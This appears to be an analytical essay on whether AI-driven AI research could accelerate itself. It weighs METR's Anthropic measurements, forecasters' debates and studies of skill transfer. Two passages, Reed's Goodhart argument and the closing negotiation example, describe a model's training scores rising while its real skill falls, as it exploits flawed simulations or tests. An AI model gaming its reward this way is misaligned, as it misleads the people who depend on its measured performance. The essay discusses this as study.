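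The formula gives the pace that a company eventually reaches, which Anthropic may not have reached yet. A loop with G above 1 would also pass through a doubling before speeding up further, so the next few measurements matter more than the present one. If the speed-up stays near 2 as models improve, the loop is probably below the threshold. If it keeps climbing while staff and hardware grow at their usual rates, the case for self-sustaining acceleration becomes much stronger.

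### Naam's case for a weaker loop

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength as Cunningham and colleagues do, its strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Their inputs give nearly the same range if labour counts for only a third of research effort. The loop would then have to be about 5 times stronger if productivity is four times as high, and about 11 times stronger if productivity is twice as high. The shortfall therefore depends on how much faster people work and how much of research is their labour, and both figures come mainly from surveys and rough cost estimates.

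Naam also points to how little research AI does without help. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Anthropic reported no research work that AI did entirely alone. A fully autonomous loop would have to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

This is a strong argument that full automation had not arrived by the summer, but it is less relevant to how strong the loop is. Agents that finish only short tasks can still speed up their users, and METR was told that assistance is the main way AI accelerates Anthropic's research. OpenAI's later figures also show clear improvement on tasks that take several hours.

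Naam expects that AI will eventually improve itself autonomously and that progress will be very rapid by the standards of other technologies. He doubts that self-improvement will run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

### The Epoch index as an outside check

Epoch AI estimates that the best score among public models has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose at about 16 points a year, which is far from a doubling of the pace.

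METR's time horizon measurements support a similar conclusion. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The horizon would therefore double every four months at 15 points a year and every two months at 30. METR's latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 17 points a year.

So public models show little sign of the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic. The acceleration may be recent and confined to models that the company hasn't released. If the pace had doubled three months ago, the best model would be less than 4 points above the old trend, and one unusually good release could have the same effect. Or the acceleration may be smaller than Anthropic's own index suggests, as METR's estimate of 1.4 with other developers' models would imply. Releasing the internal models would help to settle this, because outsiders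 could then test them.

A steady index is also only weak evidence that AI contributes nothing. With k at 6.5, a gain of 15 points a year requires effective compute to grow about tenfold a year. The index would rise at the same rate whether hardware supplied a factor of 5 and algorithms a factor of 2, or the reverse. If growth in training compute slowed while AI sped up algorithmic research, the two changes could cancel out. Outsiders have had few reliable figures for training compute since 2024, so they can't rule this out.

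The same problem applies to staff, since the workforces of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Because ideas get harder to find, AI could be supplying a growing share of the effort needed to maintain the pace without the index rising any faster. A faster rise would not prove that AI was responsible either, since a company can hire more people or buy more chips. The index can show that the pace has changed, but explaining why requires data on what went into the research.

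### Data that only the companies have

Like other researchers, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on what companies spend running AI for research. They also want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies. Finally, they would like a randomised trial in which some researchers work with a better model than others, which would measure u directly instead of inferring it from how productive people feel.

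Nearly all the evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, which also decides what to publish. METR's access makes its assessment much more credible than a company's statement about itself, but other groups can't repeat the analysis. The sceptical estimate isn't fully independent of METR, because Cunningham works there and METR helped to fund the paper. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which will add detail but won't be independent evidence. Zvi wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report. Repeating the assessment at Anthropic in six months, with the same index and access, would show whether the factor is growing, and doing it at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic is an exception.

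## Whether skill in research and engineering spreads to everything else

A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement could still produce systems that are excellent at AI research and poor at most other work. One question is whether a system can do all of AI research without general ability. If it can't, any system that could do so would already be a full AGI, and there could be no narrow AGI for AI research. A second question is whether the systems it builds would become general. Someone can be confident that narrow AI researchers are possible without being able to explain how their successors would gain other skills.

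### Whether AI research takes general ability

Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued about this for weeks in 2025. Demski initially gave a 50–60% chance that AI would be improving itself without limit by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave work like OpenAI's less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by then.

Demski began by comparing models with students. He said GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student a year later, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from human writing. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it, and argued instead from verifiable rewards, which can take a model beyond its human examples.

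Benson-Tilsen's main objection is that a language model mostly copies its concepts from people, whereas a child works out for herself what a chair is and later attaches the word to it. Demski's own experience partly supported this. Models could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it to something new. Benson-Tilsen thinks that AGI still needs new ideas of a kind most researchers never have, and that giving researchers ten times as much free time would not produce such ideas ten times as fast. He compares the trend in AI to a carriage drawn by one horse, then two, four and eight. Vehicles eventually moved enormous loads, but only after people invented something other than a bigger team of horses.

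Demski thinks current models are slightly creative. He cites an experiment in which models that saw only an unnamed function's inputs and outputs during training could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen thinks the experiment shows only that a model can attach a label to a concept it already has.

Demski also argues that people could supply the creativity for a while. In his view, AI research has always had more ideas than people to implement them. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could search the existing ideas, combine them and write the code, those 30 years might shrink to a few weeks, and researchers would learn much sooner which designs work. A participant in their live debate objected that when researchers fix a model's weaknesses one by one, new ones always appear. Demski answered that researchers trying to make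 AI more capable can fail as many times as they like, and that AI may eventually take over the work of fixing those weaknesses.

Both men made concessions. Demski lowered his probability to about 30% after spelling out what would have to happen by 2030: either one or two more changes in training as large as the move to verifiable rewards would have to be enough, or bigger models would have to be enough before the money for them ran out around 2028. He also admitted that if current models had no creativity, the wave of AI-led innovation he expected might never start, so his case might have to depend on creativity after all. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI can speed up the research that leads to AGI, though probably not by more than a factor of two, and that trained models have a "tiny but nonzero" amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems.

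Events since then have favoured Demski on speed. He imagined that by mid-2027 an experienced programmer or mathematician could hand most of the routine work to AI, which is close to how staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already work. But METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen's factor of two. That figure was about the search for missing ideas and explicitly excluded how fast companies could do what they were already doing. Benson-Tilsen also predicted that for a few years language models would not invent many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, and the proofs of 2026 haven't clearly shown otherwise.

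Cole Wyeth, a reader of the dialogue, thought Benson-Tilsen had overlooked a better argument, that models were hopeless at acting over long periods. In 2025 Claude could not run a vending machine business sensibly or make much progress in a Pokémon game. Wyeth said that if models could act competently over long periods, he would believe in short timelines with at least 75% confidence, and he accepted a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks as evidence of that ability. The time horizon METR measures on its own tests has since passed that range, but OpenAI's agents still fail most real tasks that take four to eight hours, so his condition is not yet met.

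Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of research people mean. Agents with obvious gaps in their abilities already design and run experiments that improve a known measure, so general ability doesn't seem necessary for most of the day-to-day research at AI companies. Benson-Tilsen could accept this and still deny that such research leads to general intelligence.

### Knowledge and quick learning

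Ryan Greenblatt describes the gap using psychology's distinction between crystallized intelligence, the facts and practised methods someone has already learned, and fluid intelligence, the ability to work out what to do when that knowledge isn't enough. The two tend to go together in people, because everyone has limited time to learn and quick learners accumulate more. A language model can train for far longer than a human lifetime and remember much more, so it can know more than any expert while being slower to master something new. Judging a model's intelligence by its knowledge, as people reasonably do with each other, will therefore overrate it.

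Greenblatt also distinguishes adapting within a task from learning efficiently over weeks or months, and thinks models are relatively better at adapting within a task. He expects AI to automate AI research while its abilities are still this uneven, because companies will train it heavily on the relevant tasks. AI would exceed people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years later. If automated research ran at three times today's pace, four years would produce 12 years' worth of progress, so the upper end of his range leaves time for some hard problems.

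Benson-Tilsen asked Greenblatt how automated researchers with too little fluid intelligence would create it, because the argument seemed circular. Greenblatt replied that a large amount of the current kind of research would probably be enough. The automated researchers would need some fluid intelligence, he said, but they could be somewhat worse than human engineers over a few months of work. He attributed roughly half of his view to extrapolating the automation of current research, a quarter to the trend in fluid intelligence itself, and a quarter to expecting that large numbers of automated researchers would find a way.

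The argument isn't circular, because designers can build an ability they lack if they can measure it. AlphaGo's programmers could not play Go nearly as well as their program, but they could see whether it won. The difficulty for Greenblatt is that fluid intelligence is much harder to measure than success at Go, because the unfamiliar problems used to test it become familiar once a company trains on them.

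Daniel Kokotajlo partly agrees with Greenblatt but sees a simpler cause in the training data. A model trains by predicting the next piece of text trillions of times and then solving millions of short problems, so a project lasting several days is new to it. Greenblatt thinks a person whose schooling had consisted only of eight-hour projects would still manage a year-long one after a shaky start. Kokotajlo, who used to teach philosophy to undergraduates, remembers students struggling with long essays because they had only written short ones. Longer training tasks should close much of the gap if Kokotajlo is right, whereas Greenblatt's view implies that people bring something to a long project that models would learn only slowly from such tasks.

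### Why training leaves uneven skills

Vladimir Nesov, whose analysis of computing trends Demski relied on for his 2030 cut-off, attributes the unevenness to how companies train models. The first stage, training on huge amounts of text, gives a model very wide knowledge but a weak ability to learn from the material it is given. Training on verifiable rewards then adds strong skills in the topics it covers. Nesov thinks these skills are real and that the model handles even new problems well within those topics, but far enough outside them it falls back to the weak level of the first stage.

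On this account, a model's abilities depend on which tasks it has practised, and adding tasks takes work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. A Mechanize engineer spends about a week on each environment, which is meant to correct a single failure that someone noticed in a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take one engineer about 200 years. If automated engineers were good enough, an AI company with a million of them could write all 10,000 in an afternoon.

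Nesov's most straightforward route to broader ability is for automated engineers to apply verifiable rewards to far more topics than human staff could. A model might do this for itself by turning an unfamiliar problem into a set of exercises and training on them until it had learned the missing skill. This would give it a substitute for fluid intelligence that is slower and more expensive than a person's but works on any subject where answers can be checked.

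Nesov sees two ways this could fail. Some skills may have no check that a program can apply. Models also don't yet train at this level on what they encounter after release, so a model can spend a week learning how an office works and have to start again the next week. If more of the same research solves neither problem, he thinks AI that could run a whole civilisation might take another 10 to 20 years, despite the present speed of progress.

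### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed makes the case that automated research would not fill the gaps. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would raise its scores on whatever tests it had there, and could look more and more like a superintelligence while learning little that was useful outside. Reed's argument runs as follows:

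1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example won't solve this, because for most tasks the right examples don't exist.
4. Simulations won't solve it either. Automated researchers can't tell whether a simulated task resembles one they don't yet understand, and many results depend on what other people want, which nobody knows until those people act.
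5. The data can therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

The second and third premises rest on a difference between doing a task and describing it. A program is text, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to do part of a programmer's job. For most other work, the internet holds advice and commentary but few step-by-step records. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess journalism instead of games. He finds that Claude writes persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't much good at choosing a winning strategy.

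The fourth premise is based on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner could collect the knowledge that buyers and sellers reveal through their choices. Reed illustrates it with another board game, Twilight Imperium, which takes about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and within minutes the other players do something that makes it worthless.

An AI might not need to know everything before it leaves the data centre, as long as it learns fast once outside. Reed doubts that automated researchers could design such an AI, since they would have to compare learning methods on a wide range of realistic problems, which they lack. This is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because a laboratory can invent thousands of unfamiliar games and measure how quickly a model learns each one. The games might differ from real life in some important way,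 but the laboratory would still have more evidence than Reed suggests.

Reed names some exceptions to his conclusion. AI companies are their own customers for software and for some marketing, communications and legal work, so they can gather data on these without waiting for anyone else. They could also recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but Reed expects that to be slow and very expensive. A commenter raises another possibility based on grokking, in which a neural network memorises its examples for a long time and then quite suddenly learns the general rule. With enough variety in training, broad competence might emerge just as suddenly, long before anyone had data on every job, though the commenter concedes that nobody knows how much variety that would take.

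Even if every premise holds, the argument mainly counts against a secret intelligence explosion in a sealed data centre. AI companies already sell their models to a large part of the economy, and they can learn from customers' complaints, corrections and cancelled subscriptions. Reed's limit is on speed, and it would be weakest for the companies with the most customers.

### Evidence on transfer

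Several experiments show that training a model on one subject can improve its performance on others. In the most carefully controlled of these, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies practised mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. Others practised open-ended conversation and were scored by a reward model, a second AI trained on people's preferences between answers.

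| Further training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The mathematics problems included almost no programming, yet training on them raised the code score by 24 points. It also improved conversation, but only 45% as much as conversational training did. More checkable problems would probably not have closed this gap. An earlier model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many problems from a wider range of subjects, scored 30.3 on conversation.

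Surprisingly, training on conversation improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did (last row), although the reward model never saw a correct answer. Skill spread easily from work without a checker to work with one, but only partly in the other direction. A narrow AGI would depend on the weaker transfer, from work with a checker to work without one.

The models in the main experiments had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading system, and larger models may transfer more. Another language model judged the conversations. If its preferences matched the reward model's, it would have scored the copies trained on those preferences too highly. Yin and colleagues found that the difference persisted after they controlled for the length and formatting of the answers, so shared preferences about those features can't fully explain it, though subtler ones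 might.

Skill in some subjects also spreads better than skill in others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a trained model in a subject it did not practise. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other subject, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on other subjects did little to raise the minimum for mathematics, and training on database queries lowered it by 4 points. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), which uses programs to generate puzzles, models trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on tests of cognition, even though they remained poor at the games. An AI mathematician therefore looks like a better starting point for wider ability than a database specialist.

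Reed's argument is strongest for work that models had no suitable text to learn from, and none of this refutes it there. Before the extra training began, the models in these experiments had already been trained on a great deal of code and conversation. Practice at mathematics may have taught them to use their existing knowledge more carefully, which would help in any subject their earlier training had covered in enough detail.

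### Learning from few examples

Greenblatt's forecast depends on models becoming quicker learners, and the evidence for this is thinner. Demski was encouraged by the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much text as a person encounters. The best of these models reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that this is far below what a person achieves with the same amount of language, and Demski replied that the budgets were tiny. Benson-Tilsen does not expect a language model trained on 300 times less data to match the leading models of 2025 in the next few years.

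François Chollet considers efficient learning the essence of intelligence, and he designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure it with puzzles that nobody can prepare for in detail. The third version puts the player in unfamiliar games without instructions. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, people can solve all of the games, and the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions. Such a fast rise makes it hard to argue that language models can't handle anything new. But developers could have begun training on similar games, in which case the score would reflect practice as much as quick learning.

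Alliancy reported in September that Yann LeCun still thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He may be right, but that would not necessarily be reassuring, because language models that automate research could write code and run experiments for a completely different design that might reach it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea that AI is climbing a scale of intelligence and passing people. They argue that human ability depends on tools, including AI, so AI should be compared with people who use it. This is a good reason to distrust phrases such as "exceeds people at everything", which usually refer to people working without AI. But the argument doesn't establish whether people with AI do better than AI alone. In chess, a strong program now gains little from a human partner, and the same could become true of other jobs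 one at a time, even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

### Teaching a model to negotiate

Suppose an automated AI laboratory is trying to make its next model good at negotiating. It has excellent engineers, mathematicians and researchers, all of them AIs, but no experience of negotiating.

It could start with simulations in which one copy of a model plays a buyer and another plays a seller. If a machine is worth $100,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $60,000 to make, a program can score any deal, so negotiation becomes a task with a verifiable reward. But if simulated sellers accept any profitable offer, the buyer learns to offer $62,000 and gains $38,000 every time, compared with $25,000 for a more generous offer of $75,000. Real sellers take offence at low offers. If only 40% of them accept the low offer and 90% accept the generous one, the low offer earns an average of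 $15,200 and the generous one $22,500. The model's training score would rise while it got worse at negotiating with real sellers. Better simulated sellers would help, but the laboratory needs real ones to find out how inaccurate its simulation is.

An AI could learn something about real sellers from records of past negotiations, but most are private. Models learned to program from the public code on GitHub, and as Reed points out, nothing like it exists for negotiating with the Houthis. Even a complete transcript leaves out the lowest price the seller would have taken and what would have happened after a different offer.

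The laboratory could instead reward the model for negotiating in a way that looks skilful. *RLPR* (2025) replaces the checking program with a reward for reasoning that makes a known reference answer more likely, but a negotiation has no reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) scores separate criteria for quality, which for negotiation might include asking about the other side's deadlines and not revealing one's own limit. Such criteria would probably turn a bad negotiator into a decent one. But they come from what people already believe about negotiating, and a model that satisfied all of them could still lose to an opponent who had read the same list. A reward model trained on people's preferences has the same weakness, because it learns which arguments people admire rather than which ones lead to a deal.

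The remaining option is to test the models in real negotiations. If the current model reaches agreement half the time, and the laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 55%, it needs about 1,600 negotiations with each version. A company that buys parts, rents office space and settles customers' refund claims could collect that many small negotiations in days by having its models handle them. Collecting that many for large supply contracts would take months, even with many talks going on at once, and some mistakes would not appear until the other side refused to renew.

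A good human negotiator who moves from property to shipping doesn't start from nothing, and a model with comparable fluid intelligence might need only a few dozen deals to learn a new field. The laboratory could try to develop that ability on invented games and then test it on negotiations over refunds and freight rates, where mistakes do little harm. Peace talks are too rare to practise on, so the model would have to rely on what carried over from other negotiations. Experiments so far have not tested transfer between tasks nearly as different as negotiating a refund and negotiating a ceasefire.
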